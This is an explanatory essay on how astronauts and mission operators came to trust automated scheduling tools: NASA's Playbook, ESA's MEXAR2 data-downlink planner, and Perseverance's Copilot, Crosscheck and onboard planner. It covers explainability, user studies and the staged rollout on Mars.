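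The tool for this is Playbook, a web-based program from the same group at Ames. It later became the foundation for COCPIT, the Perseverance ground tool, according to NASA's *COCPIT Mars Perseverance Rover*. The astronaut drags activities from a list onto a timeline, and Playbook marks in red any that violate a constraint.

Zheng, Shelat and Marquez (2023) report in *Facilitating Crew-Computer Collaboration During Mixed-Initiative Space Mission Planning* that by then one person had scheduled her own time with Playbook aboard the station. The trial showed that self-scheduling was possible in space, but she could not resolve a complicated series of violations within a single day. She said this was partly because she did not understand the rationale for the constraints. Playbook did not spell out the constraints' details at the time.

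She was arranging the day herself rather than reviewing a plan generated by a program, and she could not understand the constraints. Opacity is therefore still a problem when the user is in control, because somebody who has to fix a plan by hand may need to understand more than somebody who only has to approve it.

Playbook now describes each constraint and violation in simple language. It greys out the parts of the timeline where an activity cannot go, and can move a whole network of linked activities together. When it finds a way to repair a violation, it suggests the repair and applies it only if the user selects it. With these features, an astronaut can see which rule blocks an activity and how to satisfy it. She may still not learn why the rule exists, which she would need to know before asking the ground for an exception.

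Crews on simulated missions on Earth did better. Some lived in an underwater habitat for NASA's NEEMO programme, and others took part in HERA, a simulation of a long spaceflight. With little training they produced workable schedules without violations, and the underwater crews handled numerous constraints when scheduling excursions outside the habitat. Their versions of Playbook already included improvements prompted by the station trial. These may have helped, but it is unclear how much, because the crews also had different schedules to arrange.

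Zheng and colleagues found that some crew members liked to schedule their own time every day, while others preferred not to do it at all. Some wanted to add their own activities to keep other work from filling the time, and some said self-scheduling was empowering because it let them include the crew's preferences. The researchers argue that a fully automatic schedule would hide such preferences, and that crews might feel they were following it blindly. This is a prediction, because these crews did not compare their own schedules with generated ones.

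### The trust and usability experiment

Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski, in *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, measured how far people trusted Playbook. They trained 31 participants, most with little scheduling experience, who worked remotely in one of two groups. The scheduling group had to fit 24 activities into a nearly empty timeline. The rescheduling group received a timeline that already held most of the same 24 activities and had to rearrange it to fit in the high-priority ones. Both groups completed nine trials and could not leave any scheduled activity in violation of a constraint.

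Before the trials, participants filled in questionnaires about their experience, their confidence with touchscreens and their general readiness to trust automation. They rated their workload after each trial. At the end, they completed a 12-item questionnaire on trust in the system and a 26-item one on its usability.

Trust was high, averaging 5.94 on a seven-point scale, and almost identical in the two groups (5.95 for scheduling and 5.93 for rescheduling). It had no significant correlation with general readiness to trust, confidence with technology, workload or scheduling experience. With about thirty people, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.36 to count as significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. Trust did rise with all six usability ratings:

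| Usability rating | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 0.69 |
| Dependability | 0.67 |
| Efficiency | 0.64 |
| Stimulation | 0.59 |
| Novelty | 0.51 |
| Perspicuity (how easy the tool is to learn and understand) | 0.41 |

Marquez and colleagues suggest that people new to a tool learn to trust it partly through how usable they find it. The results are consistent with this, but participants answered both questionnaires at the end, so trusting Playbook may equally have led them to rate it more favorably. Some of the correlation also arises because both questionnaires ask whether the system is dependable. Perspicuity comes last in the table, but this is weak evidence that understanding matters less than appeal, because the rating concerns the tool rather than the schedule and the differences between the correlations are small for a group of this size.

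The experiment has a more basic limit as evidence about why people reject generated plans, because Playbook did not generate any. Participants did the scheduling, and the software flagged broken constraints. The rescheduling group started from a timeline somebody else had made, but was instructed to change it and could not approve it as it stood. Playbook also worked reliably throughout, so high trust was correct and participants had no opportunity to trust it too much.

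The researchers raise that possibility themselves. They were considering more automated scheduling for Playbook, and warn that it could make people accept the software's output too readily, cause more errors and eventually reduce their trust. By 2023, the Playbook team was testing the newer features in the laboratory and with HERA crews, measuring how long scheduling took, how many violations people created and how much they trusted the system. It was also recording the meetings where crews discussed their preferences, to learn which ones the constraints left out.

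## Mars Express: a generated plan that operators accepted

Mars Express, a European Space Agency (ESA) orbiter, reached Mars at the end of 2003, shortly before Spirit and Opportunity landed. In February 2005 its operators began using a program called MEXAR2 to plan how the spacecraft would send its stored data to Earth. MEXAR2 generates the whole plan at once, much as MAPGEN's full command did for a rover's day. Rover operators rarely used that command, but MEXAR2 became the standard way to plan Mars Express's data transmissions.

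### Stores that overwrite old data

Mars Express cannot observe Mars and transmit to Earth at the same time, because it must turn towards one or the other. Its instruments therefore write their data to memory first. Rabenau, Cesta and colleagues (2006) explain in *Using an Artificial Intelligence Tool to Perform Science Data Downlink Planning* that each instrument has its own store, except the camera, which has two. The science stores hold between 300 and 4,000 megabits (Mbit), or about two days of typical data. When one fills up, new data overwrite the oldest. The stores cannot share space, so one can overflow while others are nearly empty.

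The spacecraft transmits in windows that last from under 30 minutes to several hours, at 28 to 182 kilobits per second depending on the distance to Earth. Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues report in *MEXAR2 Support to Space Mission Planners* that it produces an average of two to three thousand Mbit of data a day. At 100 kilobits per second, sending 2,500 Mbit takes about seven hours. A downlink plan is a list of commands, each sending some data from one onboard store at a set time. Its main purpose is to get all the data to Earth before any of it is overwritten.

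### Finding a plan by maximum flow

Suppose that the camera's store holds 800 Mbit and the radar's holds 400. By morning, the camera has recorded 600 Mbit and the radar 300. A morning window can carry 600 Mbit. In the afternoon the camera records another 300 and the radar another 200, and an evening window can carry 800. The two windows can carry exactly the 1,400 Mbit that the instruments produce, but only if the operators divide the morning window sensibly:

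| Sent in the morning | Camera store after the afternoon's observations (limit 800) | Radar store after the afternoon's observations (limit 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera 600, radar 0 | 300 | 500, so 100 lost |
| Camera 500, radar 100 | 400 | 400, completely full |
| Camera 400, radar 200 | 500 | 300 |

*MEXAR2* (Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues, 2006) converts this into a maximum-flow problem, which means finding the most that can pass through a network of pipes of limited width. In a simplified version, each batch of data enters the network when an instrument records it, then either leaves through the next window or waits in its store for a later one. The pipe for each window is as wide as the amount of data the window can carry. The pipe for waiting is as wide as the store's capacity minus the size of the next batch, which is 500 Mbit for the camera (800 − 300) and 200 Mbit for the radar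 (400 − 200). A plan that loses no data exists exactly when the maximum flow equals the total amount of data, here 1,400 Mbit.

A standard method for such problems starts with some flow and tries to increase it, changing earlier choices where necessary. If it first gives the whole morning window to the camera, 100 Mbit of radar data cannot be sent. The method then moves 100 Mbit of camera data to the evening and gives the freed morning capacity to the radar, which produces the second row of the table.

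The calculation also detects cases that no plan can solve. If the morning window could carry only 150 of the morning's 900 Mbit, the spacecraft could store another 700 but would lose the remaining 50. A longer evening window would not help, so someone would have to move or shorten an observation.

MEXAR2 first searches for times to send housekeeping data, the records of the spacecraft's own condition, because these must reach Earth every day and each store must be sent in a single transmission. It then runs the flow calculation for the science data. If the result is incomplete, it tries another arrangement. The last step, which cannot fail, turns the amounts into commands.

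Predictions of an instrument's data volume can be wrong by 10 percent or more because compression varies. This makes the third row of the table safer than the second, where any extra radar data would overwrite stored data. MEXAR2 can make "robust" plans by repeating the flow calculation to lower peaks in storage use and keep a chosen amount of each store free.

### From an unused demonstration to daily work

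An earlier version, MEXAR, never entered service. A group at the Italian National Research Council (CNR) delivered it to ESA in May 2002, about a year before launch. *User Interaction with an Automated Solver* (Cortellessa, Cesta and colleagues, 2004) reports that users were sceptical when the project started. The developers responded with what they called the "glass box principle", that software should show its model of the problem and its solutions in terms the user understands. MEXAR's screen showed timelines of the observations, the contents of each store and the transmissions. The developers say this display was instrumental in convincing ESA staff that the solver addressed exactly their problem, and they describe users' reactions as quite positive.

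MEXAR had an intelligible display and a friendly reception, but it was not put to use. The developers had no real mission data to test it on, and Cesta and colleagues later wrote that it remained a "nice demo".

On the way to Mars and during the first checks in orbit, the operators scheduled every transmission by hand. This was so much work and left so much room for error that they soon switched to a semi-automatic tool written in Visual Basic. An operator entered how much data each instrument should send per day, and the tool produced the commands. It did not link those amounts to when the data was recorded. In the example above, it would have had the radar's daily total of 500 Mbit, but not the requirement to send at least 100 of them in the morning. Operators usually had to adjust the amounts several times to get a workable plan. The work also grew, because extra ground stations let the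 mission return several thousand Mbit a day instead of the 500 originally promised.

When the CNR group got back in touch in June 2004, the task was keeping a team continuously busy, often with overtime. The developers studied real data and delivered increasingly accurate versions of MEXAR2 over three months. For another three months, MEXAR2 and the old procedure handled the same work so that people could compare the results. Such testing lets operators judge a program against plans they already understand, and a bad plan does no harm because they can still send the old one. The mission planning team reported anomalies in each version, and the developers fixed them quickly. Cesta and colleagues do not report how often the two methods disagreed, or which plan was better when they did.

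MEXAR2 also kept the old tool's file formats. Its most important change was to read the expected data rate over time from each observation request. Its output went to the same mission planning system as before, so nobody later in the process had to change anything. This probably also made adoption less risky, since operators could easily have gone back to the old tool. Phoenix's developers noticed a similar advantage in a planner that the mission could remove.

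### Settings and alternative plans

Operators steer MEXAR2 mainly through its settings. They can rank the stores by priority, choose how strongly to guard against overwriting, rule out very short transmissions, and require a particular store to send its data on a particular day. Another setting merges many small batches of data into one. In the most demanding period that Cesta and colleagues tested, merging reduced the longest daily plan from 57 commands to 34 and the computing time from 209 seconds to 22. Shorter plans take less time to send to the spacecraft.

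At this speed, operators can generate several plans for the same days. MEXAR2 keeps them in a table with each plan's settings and quality scores. With the old tools, operators settled for a single workable plan. Now they can compare alternatives, and if every plan would lose data, they can ask the scientists in advance to change the observations.

People can use settings to control a planner only if they understand them. Cortellessa and colleagues observed two doctoral students and two research programmers using the original MEXAR. All four had experience with planning systems, but none worked on the mission. In a session of about an hour, each thought aloud while inspecting a problem, solving it and choosing a final plan. They found the displays of problems and solutions clear. But the descriptions of the algorithms and their parameters were so poor that participants preferred to choose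 among them at random.

In MEXAR, users picked between algorithms such as a "greedy solver" and a "random sampler". Most of MEXAR2's settings concern things operators already deal with, such as priorities and transmission length. ESA's operators took part in a think-aloud test of the final version, and the developers say it confirmed that the interface worked, but they give no figures.

### Planning time and lost data

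Rabenau and colleagues report that MEXAR2 cut the time spent on downlink planning by about 50 percent. Cesta and colleagues estimate the saving at "up to 50%" and add that the overtime stopped. Neither account gives the hours spent before and after MEXAR2 was introduced.

Cesta and colleagues ran MEXAR2 on four periods from the first half of 2005, 79 days in all, and it found plans that lost no data. In the hardest period, the instruments produced 80 percent as much data as the windows could carry, and in the two easiest, 20 percent or less. Data loss was calculated from the plans, not by counting data missing on Earth. The test shows that MEXAR2 could solve realistic problems, but it did not include the old procedure, so it does not show how much better MEXAR2 did than people using the Visual Basic tool.

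In ESA's *Artificial intelligence boosts science from Mars* (2008), the mission manager, Fred Jansen, says that MEXAR2 had "largely eliminated" the loss of stored data. Alessandro Donati, an office head at ESA's operations centre, says that the old method never eliminated occasional permanent losses. The article gives no count of losses before or after MEXAR2 was introduced. It also reports that more efficient transmission freed ground station time for other missions.

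All these assessments come from the tool's developers and users, who often wrote together, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Rabenau, for example, worked on planning for Mars Express, and his co-authors included Donati and two of the developers. ESA's later conduct is better evidence that operators valued the tool. *TOOLS2*, a project page from the developers' institute, ISTC-CNR, describes a maintenance agreement for 2008 to 2012, renewable each year. The agreement also covered RAXEM2, a related tool for planning commands to the spacecraft. ISTC-CNR's page for a further maintenance project, which ran from 2014 to 2020, describes MEXAR2 as still in use, with operators solving the problem weekly.

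### Why a whole generated plan was acceptable

People settle the most contentious questions before MEXAR2 runs. Scientists, operators and experts on the spacecraft's trajectory negotiate which observations to make and when. MEXAR2 takes those observations as given and works out how to deliver the data, and everybody wants all of the data delivered. If it can't fit everything in, people decide what to do. MAPGEN's full command, by contrast, also chose which observations to drop, and the operator had to defend those choices.

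The developers could also write down most of what made a downlink plan good: no lost data, few commands, some free space in each store, and respect for priorities. The original MEXAR minimised the delay between an observation and the arrival of its data. The developers later learned from working with the operators that overwriting was their main concern and that the number of commands mattered too. Operators may have accepted MEXAR2 partly because its developers found these unencoded preferences and added them, which would have been much harder for a plan covering a rover's whole day.

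The plans were also easy to follow without tracing the maximum-flow calculation behind them. In the tests, daily plans averaged between 16 and 24 commands, all of the same kind, and an operator could check a store's contents by adding what came in and subtracting what went out. A rover's plan was far longer and more varied. ESA also supplied a separate program for displaying and validating MEXAR2's results, and Rabenau and colleagues attribute the time saved to a "comprehensible end-to-end view" of the transmissions. The case therefore suggests that operators can accept a legible plan from a method they don't examine, but it is poor evidence that they will accept a plan they can't follow.

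Operators had a strong reason to switch because the old procedure led to lost observations and overtime, whereas MAPGEN's operators could build their plans in pieces. When ESA received the first MEXAR, the spacecraft had not yet launched and nobody had experienced these problems. That may be why the first version went unused, but the lack of testing on real data could equally explain it, because ESA gained both the experience and the data during the same months.

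Control over the result probably helped to overcome the initial scepticism, but it does not explain why MEXAR2 succeeded where MAPGEN's full command did not, because MAPGEN gave its users even finer control, over single activities. A better explanation is that MEXAR2's problem was narrow and the quality of its plans could be measured. Control also makes "accepted" ambiguous, since an operator who generates five plans and sends one has rejected four. The published accounts do not report how often operators kept the first plan.

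Distrust of machines played some part, since Cesta and colleagues write that ESA staff went from "initial skepticism" to great satisfaction. A good record during back-to-back testing may have changed their minds, which would fit the distrust explanation. But the software was also improving during those months, so their earlier scepticism may have been justified.

### When people delegate and when they ask for explanations

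The CNR researchers went on to study these choices experimentally. In *Key Issues in Interactive Problem Solving*, Cortellessa and Cesta (2005) had people use a scheduling system that let them either hand the whole problem to the solver or work with it towards a solution. The effect of users' expertise on their choice depended on how difficult the problem was. A preference that students show on easy exercises may therefore not hold for experienced operators planning a difficult week.

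The same experiment supported the hypothesis that people turn to explanations more often when problem solving fails. Cortellessa and Cesta (2006) re-examined both questions in *Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Systems* and looked for differences between experts and non-experts. They argued that researchers had concentrated on building mixed-initiative prototypes and paid much less attention to evaluating them.

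The link between failure and explanation fits Mars Express well. An operator has little reason to ask why a plan sends the camera's data first if it delivers all the data. If the plan loses data, the operator needs to find out which observations are competing for space before talking to the scientists. But rover operators need to explain successful plans to others, and an experiment that only records when people ask for help while solving a problem would miss that need.

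## Perseverance on the ground: explaining why an activity was left out

Perseverance's software developers also expected people to need explanations mostly when scheduling fails. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, which appeared a few months before the rover landed in February 2021, explains that if the software puts an activity at an unsuitable time, people can usually tell from the timeline which constraint somebody forgot to enter. The timeline is much less helpful when an activity is missing altogether.

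Science planners, who put together the rover's daily plan, enter activities and constraints in COCPIT, the mission's planning tool, and then run a scheduler called Copilot. *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) explains that Copilot returns a start time for each activity it can fit in and adds the heating and sleep the rover needs. COCPIT marks any activity that Copilot could not fit in and links to Crosscheck, another program, which explains why it was left out.

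### Each activity gets one chance

Copilot takes the activities in order of priority. For each one, it looks for a time that satisfies every constraint, given what it has already placed. If it finds a time, it places the activity there. Otherwise, it leaves the activity out. Copilot never moves a placed activity later in the run, whereas MAPGEN's search could do so within limits.

"Priority" here means an activity's place in the queue, which may not match its scientific importance. Copilot sets the initial order by rules of thumb, then adjusts it with a "squeaky wheel" method, which moves activities up the queue if they fail in trial runs. In the 2020 design, every activity people entered was mandatory, so they would want to know why any was left out.

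The developers chose this method for a scheduler that would later run on the rover. The rover's processor is about a thousand times slower than a 2016 desktop chip, and the scheduler gets only part of the processor's time. They conservatively estimated that one run would take 60 seconds, and backtracking would take much longer. Computers on Earth could search more thoroughly, but the developers gave Copilot the same method so the team would be ready for the onboard scheduler.

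The method also makes the schedule easier to trace, although the developers justify it only by speed. Because Copilot never moves an activity after placing it, people can replay the schedule one activity at a time. At each step, Crosscheck shows which activities Copilot had placed, which had failed, and which were still waiting, along with how much energy and power the schedule used.

Copilot can miss a workable schedule or choose a wasteful one. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, warn that operators who expect a clever choice about heating or waking may be surprised by "how 'dumb' the system actually is". The team therefore taught people to expect that nine times out of ten an activity will start as early as they have allowed.

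### Finding the point of failure

Suppose that the rover's day from the earlier example now has eight activities, in this order of priority:

1. a communications session late in the day
2. imaging
3. weather readings
4. the drive
5. three short observations, numbered 5 to 7, that use neither the arm nor the wheels
6. the arm activity, number 8

As before, imaging must start between 11:00 and 12:00, and the drive must start at least 30 minutes after imaging ends. The scientists also want a picture of the rock before the arm touches it, and they need the arm activity to finish by 13:00. Copilot first schedules imaging for 11:00–11:30 and the drive for 12:00–13:30. That leaves no room for the arm activity, which takes an hour.

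Crosscheck first looks for the earliest point in the queue at which the arm activity would have failed. It runs the scheduler again with only the first few activities, followed by the arm activity. A binary search, which halves the remaining possibilities each time, saves it from trying every point:

| Activities placed first | Arm activity | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Fits at 11:30 | The cause is later in the queue |
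| 1 to 5 | Fails | The cause is activity 4 or 5 |
| 1 to 4 | Fails | The cause is activity 4, the drive |

Finding the conflict takes three runs, and a queue of a hundred activities would take about seven. Yelamanchili and colleagues describe the drive as in direct conflict with the arm activity. The science planner can ignore activities 5 to 7 for now, because changing them would not help. One of them may still be in the way once the planner moves the drive, but the next run will show that.

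The search works because adding an activity normally only leaves less room for others. But some activities make others possible. The arm activity, for example, needs a picture from the imaging activity. If a trial contained only the communications session, the arm activity would seem to fail because there was no picture. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the trial includes every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it.

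### Finding the constraints that leave no room

Crosscheck then works out which constraints caused the failure. For each kind of constraint, Copilot has already calculated the valid intervals, the periods in which the whole activity could run without breaking that constraint. With the drive in place, the arm activity has these:

| Constraint | Valid intervals |
|---|---|
| Finish by 13:00 | 10:00–13:00 |
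| Follow imaging | 11:30–15:00 |
| Do not overlap the drive | 10:00–12:00 and 13:30–15:00 |

Crosscheck checks each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops at the first size where it finds too little time for the activity. Here each constraint alone leaves at least an hour, and so does each pair: the deadline and imaging leave 11:30–13:00, the deadline and the drive leave 10:00–12:00, and imaging and the drive leave 13:30–15:00. All three together leave only 11:30–12:00, so they form a conflict set.

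The number of combinations doubles with each additional kind of constraint, but this part of the calculation has only seven kinds, so there are at most 127 combinations. The developers knew of a faster method but found they didn't need it.

To make room for the arm activity, the science planner can change the constraints on that activity, on the drive, or on something placed before the drive. Setting the drive's earliest start to 12:30 lets the arm activity fit at 11:30–12:30. The three requests were therefore compatible, but Copilot didn't find a plan that included them all because it placed the drive as early as possible and never moved it. MAPGEN's hidden orderings caused similar conflicts, but Crosscheck identifies the drive as the obstacle.

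Letting imaging start at 10:30 looks equally promising but would fail, because Copilot would move the drive earlier too. In 2020 Crosscheck did not recommend specific changes, so people had to try a change and rerun Copilot.

People also cannot change every constraint in a conflict set. In one example from Yelamanchili and colleagues, an activity could not run during a communications session, and the session clashed with the activity's permitted times. Science planners could not realistically move the session or allow the two to overlap, so they would have to widen the activity's permitted times.

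### When the rover runs short of energy

An activity with a valid interval can still fail when Copilot adds heating and sleep. Perseverance's generator produces power constantly, but the rover uses more than the generator supplies whenever its computer is awake, so the battery charges only during sleep. Copilot rejects a start time if the activity, along with the heating and waking it requires, would drain the battery too far or draw too much power at once. It also rejects times that would make a period of sleep too short or require a heater outside its permitted hours. Different start times can fail for different reasons, and Crosscheck reports all of those reasons.

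An energy shortage usually has no single culprit, because everything the rover has done so far contributes to it. Crosscheck instead lists each use of energy up to a chosen time, largest first. Converted to watt-hours, one example in the Crosscheck paper comes to:

| Use | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|
| Preheating for driving | 232 |
| Preheating the arm | 162 |
| Preheating the camera mast | 19 |
| Everything else | 17 |

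Preheating accounts for 96 percent of the total, though nobody requested it directly. To save energy, a science planner has to work out which activities needed the heat, and perhaps move one to a warmer hour, when preheating takes less time. If the plan is 100 watt-hours short, either of the first two entries could make up the difference. The list does not show which activity should be moved or dropped, and that may be the harder question to answer in a meeting.

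The list can also mislead. If the battery was full at 11:00, nothing before then can have caused a shortage at 14:00, but Crosscheck still listed earlier uses of the battery. The developers planned to remove these from the list.

### What science planners could diagnose

The developers tested Crosscheck with its intended users every week during development. Users created plans, ran Copilot and tried to diagnose the failures. According to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, feedback was positive, and in most cases users could tell what to change just from the short note attached to the failed activity. The valid intervals helped them see how to adjust the activity's permitted times.

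Some of the wording, including "valid intervals", was unfamiliar to people without a scheduling background. Users also couldn't understand everything on the screen without knowing that Copilot works in priority order. The developers concluded that new users would need in-depth training before the rover landed.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The developers do not report how many people took part, how many failures those people diagnosed or how often their changes worked. They also did not compare people using Crosscheck with people using only the timeline, so some of the failures may have been easy to diagnose without it. The developers present Crosscheck as a way to build trust, but they do not report measuring trust or whether people kept more of Copilot's schedules.

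Crosscheck also gives written reasons only for omissions. Someone defending the drive's start time at a meeting may have to explain why it starts at 12:00 instead of 12:30. They can look up the drive's valid intervals but have to work out the answer themselves.

### Three constraints or hundreds

Crosscheck's developers found no conflict set larger than three in realistic plans, whereas MAPGEN's could contain hundreds of constraints. Crosscheck's explanations are probably much easier to read, but the two figures are counts of different things.

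Crosscheck merges all constraints of one kind before it looks for a conflict. If an activity needs five parts of the rover to be in particular states, those five requirements count as one. There are seven kinds of constraint, so a conflict set can have at most seven members. Bresina and Morris counted every link separately, including those between the low-level steps inside each activity.

Crosscheck also treats the times of earlier activities as fixed. In the example, it takes the drive's slot as given and does not include the reasons for it. MAPGEN's times were flexible, so its conflict sets had to include whatever limited them. If an operator had asked it to put the arm activity after the drive, the conflict set would have contained:

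- the earliest start of imaging
- the duration of imaging
- the gap before the drive
- the duration of the drive
- the order of the drive and the arm activity
- the duration of the arm activity
- its deadline

That takes seven constraints to describe only part of the clash that Crosscheck describes with three. A Crosscheck user can find out why the drive starts at 12:00 by going back to the step that placed it, but the count of three does not include that work.

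The maximum of three also excludes energy failures and comes from plans made before landing, while MAPGEN's figure comes from actual operations. MAPGEN did extract conflict sets, though they were unwieldy, so Crosscheck's developers go too far when they write that it did not explicitly indicate why it could not achieve a desired result.

### Who placed the science activities

Copilot was in use from the day of landing, according to Hazelrig and colleagues. Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues (2021) write in *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* that, as of March 2021, it automatically scheduled sleep and preheating. They also write that the team used it to schedule the rover's daily operations, a broader description that can give the wrong impression of what it did.

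Deliz and colleagues explain that the mission began with "pin-all" planning, in which people gave each block of activities an exact start time. They set these times by dragging blocks along COCPIT's timeline, packing them together or typing the times in. Copilot checked the times and added the heating and waking periods. If a block could not run at its assigned time, Copilot left it unscheduled without searching for another time.

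The arrangement was still in place more than a year later. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, April 2022) described a "limited planning capability" that took a plan with fixed times and added sleep and heating. People therefore placed the science activities for about the first two and a half years. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) reports that the mission introduced constraint-based planning on 25 August 2023. People could then enter a range of permitted times and the required order, and let Copilot choose the start times. This was about six weeks before the onboard planner first took over in regular operations.

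The change may have been less abrupt than the date suggests. COCPIT allowed fixed times and ranges in the same plan, and Hazelrig and colleagues say that people could practise with constraints before the onboard planner arrived. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) say in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* that the basic constraints were available at landing and the team built on them slowly. None of these accounts gives the share of activities for which Copilot had a real choice of time.

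Gaines and colleagues report that the team did use Crosscheck during those years, partly to understand the constraints on activities that people had scheduled by hand. Explaining why an activity cannot start at 12:00 is easier than explaining why it does not fit anywhere in the day. Crosscheck's early use is therefore weak evidence of whether its explanations would have persuaded people to accept science schedules that Copilot generated.

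The long use of fixed times also does not show that operators rejected Copilot's schedules, because the ground team was short of time before landing. Hazelrig and colleagues recall that six months beforehand the team was still working out what basic operations would require, and that two months later it needed at least two hours to package one set of commands. Trainers often told staff to work one way for now and expect a different way later. Distrust may have contributed to the delay, since Connell and colleagues say that agreeing on the new process and earning trust were often harder than developing the software. But they describe the whole system, including the onboard planner, and do not mention anyone turning down a science schedule from Copilot.

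From the start, the team let Copilot decide when to heat and wake the rover. Like the data transmissions on Mars Express, this was a narrow task whose goals people could largely write down. Scientists probably also cared less about when a heater came on than about when their own observations ran, so the operators had less to defend.

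## Perseverance on Mars: giving the rover control of its schedule in stages

Until October 2023, Perseverance's daily commands set exact times for each block of activities to start, the heaters to come on and the computer to go to sleep. Since 5 October 2023, a program on the rover called the onboard planner has worked out these times and revised them during the day. The team on Earth still approves a plan before the rover carries it out, but that plan gives permitted times instead of exact ones, so nobody approves the exact schedule the rover follows. Simple Planner is the mission's name for the onboard planner and its supporting ground tools, which include Copilot.

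### A schedule that changes during the day

Operators can't predict exactly how long a drive or a warm-up will take on Mars. They used to allow enough time for a bad case, so when an activity finished early, the rover stayed awake with nothing to do, which drained the battery. Parjan and Gaines's *In OBP We Trust* cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities demanded an average of 28 percent less than predicted.

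Suppose that an arm activity starts at 10:00 and should take an hour, but could take 90 minutes, and that the drive has to wait for it. Under the old method, operators would schedule the drive for 11:30. With the onboard planner, they can allow it to start at any time from 10:45 to 12:30, once the arm activity is over. If the wheels are already warm, the results are:

| Arm activity ends | Drive starts (old method) | Drive starts (onboard planner) |
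|---|---|---|
| 10:50 | 11:30 | 10:50 |
| 11:00 | 11:30 | 11:00 |
| 11:20 | 11:30 | 11:20 |

*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes two programs that share this work. The first builds the schedule by the same method as Copilot. In its first year on Mars, it took six seconds on average, a tenth of the developers' cautious estimate. The second checks about once a second whether the next activity can begin. It can start an activity early if the rover is idle or delay it if the motors are still cold. A bigger disruption, such as a failed activity, triggers a new schedule. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports 5 to 55 scheduling runs per sol, averaging about 16.

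### What operators approve

The team sends the rover a plan file. According to Connell and colleagues, the file lists each activity's priority, its expected duration and power use, and the parts of the rover that need heating. Operators also set the earliest and latest start times and a cutoff time, after which the planner stops the activity. They specify which activities must precede others and which may not overlap. Some limits apply to the whole plan, such as the lowest permitted battery charge and the charge that must remain when the next plan takes over.

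Operators can make an ordering strict or loose. In one test that Parjan and Gaines describe, activity C required activity A to succeed. Activity D required only that C had finished or had been dropped from the schedule, and E depended on D in the same way. When the testers made A fail, the planner dropped C but still ran D and E. The looser rule keeps one failure from cancelling the rest of the day's activities. It also prevents D from running before C, so the activities stay roughly in the order operators planned.

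The planner cannot move communications sessions. It carries out activities by starting command sequences, just as the old method did, and its requests to sleep or wake go through the same checks as commands from Earth. Gaines adds that the software protecting the rover from human mistakes, for example by monitoring temperatures and power, also protects it from mistakes by the planner.

Even a modest set of limits allows many possible schedules. Hazelrig and colleagues recall that the team originally planned to simulate all of them, the "multiverse", and rule out bad outcomes before approving a plan. The team now simulates the most likely case and fixes the problems that appear there. They argue that this is generally enough because the time windows, orderings and heating rules already determine most of the day's schedule. The team also avoids plans that branch, so that the rover doesn't,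 for example, drill a rock when operators expected it to drive.

A reviewer can therefore check the limits and one probable schedule, but has to rely on the planner to keep every other schedule within those limits. The case for approving any plan then rests partly on how the planner was tested. After the plan runs, a ground tool uses the rover's data to add the actual times to a copy of the plan. The old method did not need this step because the approved plan was already an adequate record of what had happened.

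### Testing the planner on Earth

Most of the testing for the first release took place in spring 2022, after Perseverance had spent more than a year on Mars under the old method. Parjan and Gaines report that 32 groups of tests covered 154 requirements. The testers found 57 anomalies and resolved them by correcting the software or adding a workaround, such as a new flight rule. Several of the most serious anomalies involved heating. Reich and Chien count 35 groups, 182 test cases and 59 problem reports for the whole campaign.

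Developers of planners for simpler spacecraft had tested them mainly by simulating whole scenarios. Reich and Chien explain that this was not enough for Perseverance, because its schedule can change with every early finish, cold motor or low battery. Their team focused on testing single abilities, such as keeping activities in order or waking the rover on time. It also converted plans the rover had already carried out into the new format and ran the planner on them. Because it had hundreds of real plans, the team dropped a series of tests with random variations, which they say would have been critical if the planner had gone into use at landing.

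The mission had hoped to start using the planner 90 days after landing, according to *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024). It missed that target by more than two years, but the delay gave testers realistic days to test with and operators a familiar method to fall back on.

### From dummy activities to a full sol

Waldram describes the rollout as "crawl, walk, run". In the crawl stage, between May and July 2023, the team gave the planner control of the real rover in three trials. The first lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved no machinery. The planner started some of them early or late and stopped those that ran too long. The second trial added communications sessions, heating and sleep to the dummy activities. In the third, the planner ran a whole sol of real science and engineering work.

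Specialists prepared the plans for these trials well in advance, so the trials showed that the software worked on the rover, but not that an ordinary shift could write such plans in the time available. A rehearsal in August 2023 tested that. Staff followed the normal timeline, ran their plan on a nearly identical rover on Earth and used the results to plan the next sol. They fully met every objective except continuing heating from one plan into the next, which they met in part. Waldram notes that JPL had rarely, if ever, attempted such a rehearsal while a Mars surface mission was under way.

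Regular use began with the walking stage, which Waldram compares to an accordion. Activities could start earlier or later and take more or less time, but they stayed in the same order. In the running stage, the planner could also reorder activities within the operators' constraints, and drives could start earlier and last longer. Operators could mark activities as optional, to run only if the rover had time and energy to spare. Hazelrig and colleagues say that all the capabilities the operations side wanted had come into use by May 2024.

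### Preparing operators and scientists

In July 2023, more than 150 staff attended "Flight School", a course of seven sessions with over ten hours of material. Teams also practised writing constraints in exercises that did not involve the rover's software. For about the first six months of regular use, the mission added a temporary role to its shifts, the onboard planner (OBP) Chair. This expert on the planner's behaviour helped to check the new plan files and reconstructed what the rover had done. Engineers in other roles then took over these duties.

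According to Moffi and colleagues, the scientists worried instead that a "shiny & new" system would harm the science and divert attention to debugging. From February to May 2023, the developers met the instrument teams every week. In Waldram's summary, they told the teams that the planner could adjust the times of activities, but scientists still controlled what the activities contained and when they were allowed to happen. The developers also promised that the science would not suffer, and argued that saving energy would matter more as the rover's generator weakened with age.

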